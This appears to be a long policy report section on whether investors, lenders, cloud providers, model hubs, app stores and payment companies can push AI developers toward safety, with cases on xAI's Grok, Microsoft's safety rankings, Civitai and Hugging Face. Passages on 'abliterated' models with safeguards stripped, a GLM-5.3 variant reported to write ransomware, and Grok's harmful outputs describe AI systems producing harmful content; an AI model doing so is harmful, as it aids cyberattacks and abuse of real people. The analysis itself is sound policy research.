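OpenAI's experience suggests that formal control has limits too. In November 2023 its nonprofit board, which had no duty to investors, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, investors, who had no votes, used their influence to push for his return, and the company reinstated him within five days. Fortune (2026) describes a paper arguing that the episode hurt both investors and safety, because the directors and leading researchers who cared most about safety have since left.

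### xAI's fundraising during the Grok scandal

Refusing to invest in a company works only if others don't invest instead. The finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen studied investors who avoid companies on ethical grounds and found that they affected the companies' cost of capital too little to change what the companies invested in. They advised such investors to buy the shares and use the voting rights, but this helps little at companies where shareholder votes have little influence.

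In January 2026 xAI provided something close to a natural test. It was raising money just as the scandal over Grok's sexualised images broke.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | News outlets report that xAI is seeking $15 billion at a valuation of about $230 billion |
| Late December 2025 | The images begin to spread widely on X |
| 6 January 2026 | xAI announces that it has raised $20 billion, from investors including Fidelity, Nvidia and the Qatar Investment Authority |
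| 10–12 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; the British regulator Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X |
| 16 January | Tesla agrees to invest about $2 billion in xAI |
| 2 February | SpaceX announces that it is buying xAI, at a reported valuation of $250 billion |

The scandal does not appear to have hurt xAI financially. The company raised $5 billion more than its reported target, and its valuation rose by about 9% within a month. Authorities in India, France and Britain had raised the matter before 6 January, so the investors had some warning, but none is publicly known to have pulled out.

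The result could have other explanations. Investors had probably agreed the main terms before the images spread, and withdrawing at the last moment would have been awkward and perhaps a breach of contract. The later deals are even weaker evidence, because Musk ran Tesla and controlled SpaceX. Tesla's investment does illustrate how little an advisory vote can matter. In November 2025, more of its shareholders voted for investing in xAI than against, but so many abstained that the proposal fell short of a majority, and Tesla invested anyway.

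Nobody knows what xAI would have raised without the scandal, so investors may have penalised it in a way that does not show in the public figures. The safest conclusion is that a major public safety failure did not stop a frontier developer from raising money. Investors may also have seen the images as a problem that xAI could fix with a filter, and they might react differently to evidence that a developer had lost control of a model.

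### What lenders and credit raters look at

Lenders gain less than shareholders from a successful gamble, so they ought to be more cautious, and they can write their demands into a contract. Some companies already have sustainability-linked loans, in which the interest rate changes, often by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, if the borrower misses an agreed target. If missing a safety target added 0.05 points to the rate, a developer that had borrowed $10 billion would pay an extra $5 million a year. A clause that let the lender demand the $10 billion back would give the developer a much stronger reason to meet the target.

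Mills reports that Anthropic warned that failing to meet some obligations could trigger defaults on others, force it to repay debt early and endanger its access to computing power. If one important lender made a safety commitment a condition of its loan, breaking that commitment could therefore put the company in default on other contracts. No frontier developer is publicly known to have accepted such a condition.

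Many of the likely lenders are also suppliers, which earn more when a developer trains and runs more models and so have a reason not to demand a pause. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it financing to help pay for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. In an interview for Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes describes large cloud companies as financing their own customers. A developer may also expect such a supplier to rescue it, much as banks' lenders expect governments to rescue banks.

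Large fixed payments can discourage caution. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts Anthropic's future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion. If the company paid this evenly over ten years, it would owe about $3.5 billion a month, compared with revenue of roughly $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. If it held back a new model for six months, it would pay about $21 billion for leases while earning nothing from that model, though older models would still bring in money.

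Credit rating agencies could make lenders' judgments more consistent, but safety matters to them only if it affects whether a borrower will repay. In September 2025 Moody's warned about the software company Oracle's very large AI contracts because Oracle would depend on a few AI companies to pay their bills. Investment analysts have a similar focus. PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic a governance score of 8.0 before the filing and expected the score to end up between 5.5 and 8.5, depending partly on whether the founders had control and whether the trust survived. The score did not measure how well Anthropic tests its models.

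Rating agencies can respond to a safety failure once it becomes expensive. In 2017 hackers stole data on about 147 million people from Equifax, a company that keeps credit records and that most of the victims had never chosen to deal with. In May 2019, after Equifax had set aside about $690 million for the resulting legal costs, Moody's lowered its outlook for the company from stable to negative and cited the breach. Moody's acted 20 months late, but it responded to harm to outsiders because lawsuits and regulators had made that harm expensive for Equifax.

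### When investors gain from speed

Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so other people bear any damage beyond the company's value. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of Anthropic, which implies that the company was worth around $1.5 trillion at the November price.

Suppose that releasing a model early would add $100 billion to the value of a $1.5 trillion company, but would also add one percentage point to the chance of a $16 trillion disaster, on the scale of Covid-19. The expected damage is $160 billion, which exceeds the gain, so society should want the company to wait. Shareholders can lose only the company's value, so their expected loss is 1% of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion. Early release therefore gives them an expected net gain of $85 billion. Better disclosure would not change their preference, because they would favour early release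 even if they understood the risk perfectly. A law that made the company liable might change it for smaller disasters.

Competition adds to this pressure to move quickly, because the first developer to release a better model may win customers who then find it hard to leave. Rolfes treats models that go rogue as a real operational risk for Anthropic's investors, who could suffer through lawsuits, regulation or lost trust. But he also tells them to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models, so an investor who follows his advice will sometimes see a safety measure as bad news.

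Index funds and large pension funds have different interests because they own part of almost every company. Take a fund with $10 trillion of investments that include 5% of the developer. The early release would bring it a little over $4 billion through that stake. If the disaster cut the value of its other holdings by 10%, the extra one-point risk would cost it about $10 billion on average, so it should oppose the release. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are the closest real examples, and they cast almost no votes for the AI proposals in Morningstar's study. But those proposals were mostly about matters such as misinformation and advertising, so the votes are weak evidence of how the three would vote on a proposal about catastrophic risk.

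## Whether cloud providers can refuse computing power or a sales channel

A large cloud provider can stop renting a developer the chips it uses to train and run its models, or drop those models from the online catalogue where businesses buy them. Losing the chips would be much worse, because a developer dropped from the catalogue can still sell directly, while one that relies on rented chips would struggle to replace tens of thousands of them quickly. Neither threat would worry a developer that owns its data centres and sells mostly through its own products.

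### What a provider can see

The idea of using cloud providers this way comes mainly from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do when they check customers for money laundering. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what their largest customers were doing, and restrict customers who broke the rules. Most of the proposal concerns legal duties, but Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers could write safety conditions into their terms of service and enforce them without a government, which would be a form of market discipline.

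The table summarises their assessment of what a provider can learn.

| Information | What the provider can learn |
|---|---|
| Who the customer is | It already collects names, payment details and internet addresses, though a determined customer can fake many of these |
| How many chips the customer rents, and for how long | Billing records show this, and customers can hardly disguise it |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Providers already monitor these for maintenance; customers could disguise them, probably at some cost in speed |
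| Whether the customer is training a large model or running one | The provider could probably work this out from the data above |
| The code, the training data, and whether the developer ran a particular safety test | The provider cannot learn this without direct access to the customer's code and data |

Billing records alone can show whether a customer could have trained a very large model. The calculation is:

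operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second. Together they would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations at full speed, or about 6 × 10^25 at a more realistic 40%. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, so the provider would have good reason to ask what the customer was doing.

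Identifying the type of work is harder. Heim and colleagues cite software that distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy, using data from a collection of more than 3,000 computing jobs. They warn that commercial workloads vary more than those in such studies, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A developer could also split its work among several providers.

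These limits would make it hard for a provider to enforce the Seoul commitments. A provider could probably notice that a developer had started running a large new model for the public, but it could not tell whether the developer had first tested the model for biological risks, or whether the results had crossed the developer's own threshold. Heim and colleagues hope that secure hardware will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing their data. Until then, the provider would need evidence from someone else, such as an auditor's report.

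Tan (2026) notes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor customers' workloads, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical means to do so.

### What became of customer checks

The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* of January 2024 would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. By March 2025 the rule had not been finalized, and President Trump had revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty.

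American policy has since concentrated on keeping computing power from China. A chip-export rule published in January in the Federal Register (2026) made some sales to China conditional on the buyer screening its own customers, to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would authorise restrictions on renting advanced chips to customers in countries of concern, but the bill was still moving through Congress in July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

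The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, then acted without the new law. Since 2009 it had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that position. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

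The rule should catch arrangements like the one Tan describes, in which a Shanghai start-up used about 2,300 newer Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. But the restriction depends on a customer's nationality, not its safety practices, so a provider may need a licence to rent chips to a careful Chinese developer but can rent any number to a careless American one. The rule could still help safety indirectly if it leads providers to learn more about their biggest customers, although Tan points out that customers can hide behind shell companies or spread their work across several data centres.

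The US government has also come close to using cloud providers against a frontier developer for reasons unrelated to safety. As Hegseth first described it, his ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic would have covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell to the Pentagon and supply Anthropic with computing power, but a court blocked the ban.

### What it takes to enter a catalogue

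Businesses like cloud catalogues because they can buy a model under an existing contract and security approval. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year in revenue, a quarter of it through one catalogue, and half of those customers would buy directly if the catalogue dropped the model. Losing the listing would cost the developer $1.25 billion a year. Avoiding that loss would justify an audit and a good deal of safety work, though perhaps not a long delay to an important model.

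Microsoft checks prominent models in its catalogue for malware, hidden backdoors and tampering, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*. These checks protect buyers from corrupted files, but buyers learn little from them about whether the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities.

In June 2025 Microsoft went further and began ranking models by safety. Sarah Bird, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, announced the plan in a Financial Times interview, as reported in PYMNTS's *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety*. Liu (2025) explains in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* that Microsoft gives each model prompts from HarmBench, a public test that tries to elicit harmful behaviour in seven categories, including cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons. The model's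 score is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that work, so a model that responded harmfully to 30 of 400 prompts would score 7.5%. Buyers can also see a chart that plots safety against quality.

Liu concedes that no single public benchmark covers every aspect of safety and that many are now so easy that they no longer separate good models from bad ones. Like Gray Swan's results, the scores cannot show whether a developer followed its own release rules. The ranking puts some pressure on developers, but a model at the bottom stays on sale. In April 2026, Microsoft's *Model benchmarks* still described the leaderboards as a preview and advised against relying on them for live products.

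Amazon and Google publish less about how they decide which models to accept. Their public rules mainly cover the security of the software and what customers may do with it. None of the three providers is publicly known to require a published safety framework or an independent safety audit before listing a model, though their contracts with developers are private and could include such a requirement. Microsoft's supplier rules may apply to some developers whose models it sells, but a developer can meet those rules even if its model is unsafe.

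### How Microsoft handled Grok

Microsoft's handling of Grok 4 is the best evidence of what a provider does when its own staff consider a model unsafe. *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025) cites a report in The Verge that Microsoft's testers returned "ugly" safety findings on the model. In August 2025, a month after Grok had praised Hitler on X, Microsoft limited Grok 4 to a private preview for selected customers.

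Microsoft later opened Grok 4 to its other customers. Microsoft said in *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* that it had spent the previous month working with xAI on safety. This looks like a modest success for commercial pressure, since xAI had to wait for a wider launch and did some safety work in the meantime.

The work did not satisfy Microsoft's evaluators. Microsoft's catalogue entry *Grok 4* warns that they found the model "less aligned" than others that Microsoft evaluated and sells directly. Microsoft still sold the model, along with two later versions that carry similar warnings. Its entries *Grok 4.20 Reasoning* and *Grok 4.3* both describe the model as "less safe" than its alternatives and more likely to produce harmful content.

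In September 2026 Microsoft began adding Grok to Copilot, its assistant for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Grok is off by default and available only to customers in an early-access programme (Shintaku, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Copilot adds SpaceXAI Grok models for Word, Excel, PowerPoint*). Microsoft also left the EU and the UK out of the preview, according to *Grok Models coming to M365 Copilot* (Quickenden, 2026).

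Selling a model with a warning is defensible. A company that uses Grok to summarise spreadsheets can add its own filters, and a blunt warning is more useful to it than most system cards. But a warning leaves the decision to customers, who have little reason to reject a model because it might harm someone else. If Microsoft will sell a model that it publicly calls less safe than the alternatives, it seems unlikely to drop a popular one because the developer missed an audit deadline.

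### Why Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit

Large providers sometimes withdraw service. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that a unit of the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review led by an outside law firm and said that its standard terms prohibited this use.

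In September Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that the unit used. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report. The evidence included the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Heim and colleagues expect providers to have usage records of this kind, but Microsoft acted on them only after journalists had told it what to look for.

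The withdrawal also had limited effect. The Guardian's sources said the unit moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first report and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud (reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*). Amnesty International points out that Microsoft continued to supply other products to the ministry.

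The case shows that a provider will enforce its own terms against a powerful customer, on behalf of people who are not its customers. Enforcing an AI safety standard would be harder. Microsoft had to establish how a customer was using its service, whereas to enforce the Seoul commitments it would have to judge whether a developer had assessed a model's risks properly. The surveillance had already happened and caused a public scandal, while a developer that skips a test may never hurt anyone. Microsoft could also cut off part of one ministry's account without giving up a major source of growth.

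### Supplier, investor and rival

A cloud provider that refused to serve a frontier developer would lose a customer, and any shares it owned in that developer might fall in value. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all own shares in developers they supply.

Suppose a provider makes a profit of $4 billion a year from renting chips to a developer and owns 10% of the developer, a stake worth $150 billion. If the provider refused service for six months, it would lose up to $2 billion in profit, or less if it could rent the chips to someone else. If the refusal also reduced the developer's value by a tenth, the provider would lose another $15 billion on its shares. In this example, the provider's shares give it a much stronger reason to keep the developer running than its rental profit does.

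The stake also gives the provider a reason to prevent an accident that might ruin the developer. The provider could press for better safeguards in private, where a disagreement would not frighten other investors. This may already happen, but outsiders cannot rely on it because they cannot see it.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all make their own models, so each might gain customers by refusing to serve a rival. Even a refusal made for good safety reasons would therefore look self-serving. Microsoft's safety ranking has a milder form of this problem, because it covers models from developers that Microsoft competes with or partly owns.

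A cloud provider that has signed a multi-year contract for computing power usually cannot add a safety condition to it without the developer's consent. The provider has the most leverage when the developer needs more chips, especially if chips are scarce. But a developer that spends billions also has leverage, and a rival provider may offer the same capacity without the condition.

### Antitrust and joint refusal

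If the large providers all refused a developer together, it could not simply move to another one, but competition law makes a joint refusal risky. An American company acting alone can generally choose its customers, while an agreement between competitors to shut someone out may be an illegal boycott. When Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, citing violent posts that broke its terms, Parler sued and alleged a conspiracy with Twitter. The judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service and found very little evidence of a conspiracy. A written pact between Amazon, Google and Microsoft to refuse a customer would be direct evidence of an agreement between competitors.

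Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In an earlier case that is even closer to AI, Radiant Burners alleged that gas companies refused to supply gas for its heaters because their trade association had not given them a seal of approval. It said the association's tests were not objective and its competitors had influenced them. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed in 1961. An AI developer that lost access to chips after failing a test its rivals had helped to write could make a similar complaint.

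Heim and colleagues mention that regulators in the United States and Britain have been examining the ties between cloud companies and AI developers. They expect their own proposal to have little effect on competition because it covers only the few customers with very large workloads. That argument is stronger for legally required checks than for a refusal that competitors organise among themselves.

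A published, neutral condition would reduce the legal risk. For example, an independent body could specify that any developer using more than a certain amount of computing power needs a recent audit at AAL-1 or above. Each provider would decide for itself whether to adopt the condition and would apply it to its own models as well. Outside auditors would judge the results, and a developer that failed could appeal. The threshold would spare small companies the cost of an audit. These features wouldn't guarantee a court's approval, but they would make the condition look much less like a way to exclude rivals.

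It would not solve the commercial problem. If providers decide separately, the first to adopt the condition may lose a very large customer to a competitor that has not.

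## Whether model hubs, app stores and payment companies can refuse distribution

Model hubs, app stores and payment companies could each turn an AI developer away. A developer that releases an open-weight model doesn't need a cloud provider to sell it, because users can download the files and run them themselves. They usually get the files from a hub, a website where people share models. Hugging Face is the largest hub, and its catalogue, *Models*, listed almost 3.2 million models in October 2026. Other hubs include GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing software; ModelScope, which the Chinese company Alibaba runs; and Civitai, which specialises in image generators. Apps need a place in Apple's or Google's store, and sites that charge users generally need a company to process card payments.

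### From upload to local use

| Step | What happens | What a platform can do |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | The developer posts the model's weights and a description | Refuse the model, or ask for evidence first |
| Discovery | Users find it through search or a list of popular models | Hide it or attach a warning |
| Access | Users download it or try it on the hub's own computers | Require an account, make users accept terms, admit only approved people, or switch off the online demo |
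| Modification | Users retrain it or strip out its safeguards, then post their own versions | Remove those versions or ban the people who post them |
| Local use | Users run it on their own machines | Nothing |

If a model is too large for a home computer, most people would have to rent chips to run it, which gives a cloud provider another chance to refuse. One DeepSeek model in Hugging Face's catalogue has 763 billion parameters, which would fill about 763 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. A good home graphics card has 24 gigabytes. Image generators are much smaller, and many run on a home computer.

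### Why models are hard to moderate

*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) examines how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai decide what to host. A hub has to treat a model both as content, because it can reproduce material from its training data, and as a tool, because much of the harm depends on how people use it. The hub could judge a model by its developer's intentions, by past misuse or by its capabilities. Intentions are the easiest to judge because moderators can often find them in the model's description. Judging capabilities takes testing and expertise, but it is the closest of the three to what developers agreed to do in the Seoul commitments.

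Gorwa and Veale found that model hubs prefer milder measures to removing models. In 2022 a YouTuber posted GPT-4chan, a language model trained on an internet forum notorious for hateful posts, to Hugging Face. The hub's chief executive first offered to keep it online if its creator added warnings and disabled the features that made it easy to use. Staff eventually blocked all access, partly because they couldn't find a way to limit the model to researchers.

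Licences give a hub another reason to refuse distribution. Many developers attach licence conditions to their models, and Hugging Face's 2023 policy let it restrict content that broke them. That year it removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping singing, on the grounds that the licence of the underlying software prohibited political uses. Gorwa and Veale doubt that a hub should enforce arbitrary licences, some of which are vague or would suppress legitimate satire. Licences are also poorly suited to market discipline because the developer writes them. A developer could forbid people from stripping out its safeguards, but nobody can use the licence to punish the developer for skipping a safety test.

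In July 2025, Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image models, banned the use of its models to generate sexually explicit content. In response, Civitai withdrew Stability's core models from its online image generator, according to its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025).

### What hubs require in 2026

No major model hub is publicly known to require a safety test before it hosts a capable model. Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware, and Microsoft runs similar checks, but these checks do not test for dangerous abilities.

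Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the hub had more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards. Such a model will help with a cyberattack if asked, but its creator can say that it does not break the policy because it was not "designed" for one.

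Enforcement is uneven even when a model's purpose is clear. In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". The same user's other abliterated version stayed up, though users must accept conditions to access it. Another user's version also stayed up. It was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its creators say it produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed only one.

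These models are a concern. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests after researchers removed its restrictions. But some people want uncensored models for legitimate security research or because ordinary models refuse harmless questions, and a ban on all 6,500 would also block those uses.

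Image tools get little more scrutiny. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by AI Forensics, a European watchdog, which found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain request. Only 3% of tools had any moderation, a figure that must come from a larger sample.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face may not make the hub stricter. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open-weight models, so it has a commercial reason to keep the catalogue large.

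### How many deepfake models there were

The best measurements of a harmful category of model come from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study that counted models built to produce images of real, identifiable people. Most were LoRAs, small add-on files that teach an existing image generator something new, such as one person's face. Someone with a good home computer can make one from as few as 20 photographs in as little as 15 minutes.

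By December 2024, Civitai had 34,439 models that their creators had tagged "Celebrity", with about 14.9 million downloads in total. Not all of the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, and about half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted only one.

They then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of two popular image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, to judge whether each one targeted a real person.

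| Hub | Variants examined | Deepfake models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai | 10,191 | 1,884 | 18% |
| Hugging Face | 5,158 | 197 | 4% |

About 96% of the deepfake models targeted women. The comparison between hubs is rough, because the researchers applied a different download threshold to each and, on Civitai, counted only LoRAs. For ethical reasons they did not generate images, so they inferred sexual purposes from tags and descriptions. The totals are probably too low, since they leave out privately shared models.

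Civitai banned suggestive images of real people on its site, but users could post a model that made such images as long as its sample pictures were modest. The results were better where Civitai had a clear rule and enforced it. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce photorealistic images of children, and Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material.

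### How card processors changed Civitai

Civitai relied on a card processor to collect payment for memberships and for Buzz, a credit that users spend on generating images. In spring 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned content depicting incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. It also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped people from earning money on it.

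Civitai said in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that the new rules had not been enough to keep its card processor, and that some payment companies consider generative AI sites high-risk, especially those that allow adult content. Card payments stopped on 22 May, a day earlier than planned.

On the same day Civitai announced a much broader ban that would remove every model and image of a real person, however innocent, including film characters with a recognisable actor's face. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, an American law against nonconsensual intimate images, which President Trump had signed that week. Neither law banned harmless pictures of celebrities, so pressure from payment companies probably explains why the rule went so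 far.

Many of Civitai's users moved to a rival, Tensor.Art, which then restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July 2025 under the same pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

Civitai had enough cash to last months, turned to cryptocurrency and bank transfers, and survived. In October 2025 it relaunched Civitai Green as a separate site that took cards and banned adult content, while its main site still allowed it (Civitai, 2025). The payment companies had separated their cards from the adult material, but much of that material stayed online.

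Civitai deleted at least 50,000 AI models of real people. But users had been downloading them since early May, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that they had re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. The copies had names like "Test model", so searching for a celebrity's name would not find them. A separate website matched each deleted model to its new address.

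404 Media found nothing in Hugging Face's policy that explicitly banned models of real people, and the company did not respond to the outlet. Hawkins and colleagues had read the policy differently a few months earlier, because it prohibited content published without the consent of the people represented. A hub that wanted to enforce a safety standard would need clearer wording.

### Why Grok stayed in the app stores

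Apple and Google control the main ways apps reach phones. Both removed Parler from their app stores in January 2021, the same month Amazon stopped hosting it. Apple readmitted the app that spring after Parler tightened its moderation.

On 9 January 2026 three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until Elon Musk dealt with the sexualised images (Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). The senators argued that the images broke the stores' rules. They also pointed out that both companies had quickly removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of American immigration agents (AppleInsider, *Senators tell Apple to remove X, Grok from App Store*).

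Reuters' *Democratic senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app stores* (2026) reports that Apple and Google did not immediately answer questions, and neither company is publicly known to have removed either app. X had by then limited some of Grok's image generation to paying users, but subscribers could still use the tools, according to MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026). Within a week, X said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

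Apple or Google may have threatened X in private, but regulators in several countries were also acting that week, so it is unclear how much the app stores contributed. Investors applied no visible pressure, and xAI still raised money that month.

### What made companies act

| Case | Who could refuse | Apparent trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Hugging Face | Hateful output and an outcry among researchers | Access blocked |
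| Models of real people, 2025 | Card processors | Sexual content | Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models |
| X and Grok apps, 2026 | Apple and Google | Sexualised images of women and children | No known removal |
| GLM-5.3 variant, 2026 | Hugging Face | A label that advertised cyberattacks | Model removed, similar ones kept |

In every case, the companies acted over something an ordinary person could recognise as offensive or probably illegal. None of them is known to have asked whether a developer had published a safety framework, tested its model for biological risks or hired an auditor.

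Payment companies could ask AI developers to follow safety standards. Mastercard's rules let it restrict any transaction it believes may damage its brand, which is broad enough to cover sales by a reckless developer. But processors have less incentive to drop a large developer than a small site. Suppose a processor keeps 1% of the payments it handles. A site with $20 million a year in card sales earns the processor $200,000, and one scandal could easily cost more than that. A developer with $10 billion a year in card sales would earn it $100 million, so the processor would need a far better reason to drop it. A developer that sells mainly to large businesses could also manage without cards, because those customers can pay by bank transfer.

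A company's size probably mattered to the app stores too. Parler was small, whereas removing X would have angered a great many phone owners and Elon Musk, who had the money and temperament to fight back.

### Why removal fails once copies exist

Removing a file from a hub does not delete the copies that people have already made. If n people have downloaded a model, and each independently has a chance q of sharing it again, the chance that at least one does is:

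1 − (1 − q)^n

If only one downloader in 1,000 would re-share a model, the chance that at least one person does so is about 63% after 1,000 downloads and above 99.9% after 10,000. Popular models pass 10,000 downloads quickly.

AI models and programs have spread despite limits on their distribution. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA language model only to approved researchers, but someone soon put it on BitTorrent, which lets users pass files directly to one another. In 2019 GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, a program that made fake nude pictures of women, but Gorwa and Veale found several still on the site in 2023. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises a service that turns models from hubs into BitTorrent links that "can never be taken down".

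Hubs could cooperate to find copies of deleted files. Civitai gives each file a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, and an identical copy has the same hash whatever its name. Hugging Face could have checked its own files against the hashes of those Civitai had deleted. But changing even one byte of a file produces a different hash, so an uploader who knew about the check could easily evade it.

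Removal still has some value, because many people who would use a harmful model if it were one click away would not go looking for a BitTorrent link. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, expected the ban to significantly hamper the making of nonconsensual pornography, at least for a time. Removal therefore helps against harms that grow with the number of casual users, but much less against a determined group seeking a model that could help it make a weapon, because one surviving copy would be enough.

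A hub that wanted to enforce a safety standard would therefore have to act before the first upload. Gorwa and Veale think hubs cannot analyse every model for every harm and will need outside help. Few developers train highly capable models from scratch, so Hugging Face could ask only those developers for an independent test report rather than analyse all 3.2 million models. A developer that refused could still post its model on ModelScope or its own website, and would lose little if it earned nothing from downloads. Hugging Face would then have to keep other users from uploading copies.

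## Why commercial pressure protects customers better than outsiders

Most of the businesses in the earlier sections acted when a supplier threatened their own data, money or reputation. They have much less reason to act for third parties, who are harmed by a product but have no contract with the firm that made it. If a retailer's AI agent refunds the wrong orders, the retailer loses money and will pay for a more reliable agent. But the retailer loses nothing if criminals use the same AI model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital can't put pressure on the model's developer by cancelling an order if it isn't a customer.

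### How Tsoy's model works

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much an AI developer and its business customers would invest in safety if they cared only about profit. In the paper's example, competing travel agencies use chatbots built on the same AI model to answer travellers' questions. The chatbots cut costs but sometimes give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. The developer does not bear this damage, so it gains from safety only because the agencies will pay more for a safer product.

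The companies make their decisions in four stages:

1. The developer decides how much to invest in safety. This makes the AI model safer for every customer.
2. Each customer bargains with the developer over the fee, and the two split the gain from using the AI model according to their bargaining power.
3. Each customer decides how much safety work to add, for example by training the AI model further on its own data. This work helps only that customer.
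4. The customers compete with one another by deciding how much to sell.

Each company looks ahead to the later stages, so Tsoy solves them in reverse order. At the third stage, a customer keeps adding safety work until one more unit would cost more than it saves. That gives the customer a target:

k = (β × b × A ÷ λ)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k | The total safety work the customer wants behind its product, measured in examples for safety training |
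| b | What avoidable accidents add to the customer's cost per sale before any extra safety work |
| β | How quickly accidents fall as safety work increases; if β is 1, doubling the work halves the avoidable accidents |
| A | How much profit the customer loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit |
| λ | What one more training example costs the customer |

Suppose β is 1 and b × A ÷ λ is 10,000. The target is then the square root of 10,000, or 100 units. This target counts everyone's work, so if the developer's investment is worth 60 units to a customer, that customer adds 40. If it is worth 100 or more, the customer adds nothing.

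### Who invests too much and who too little

Competition can make customers invest more in safety than they would choose as a group. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it wins business from its rivals. The agency gains from this, but the industry as a whole doesn't, because the sales only move from one member to another. With five customers selling moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and a β of 1, the formulas give each customer a target about 53% above the level that would maximise the industry's profit.

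However, new competitors can lower the level of safety that existing companies aim for, because each one leaves them with fewer sales over which to spread the cost of safety work.

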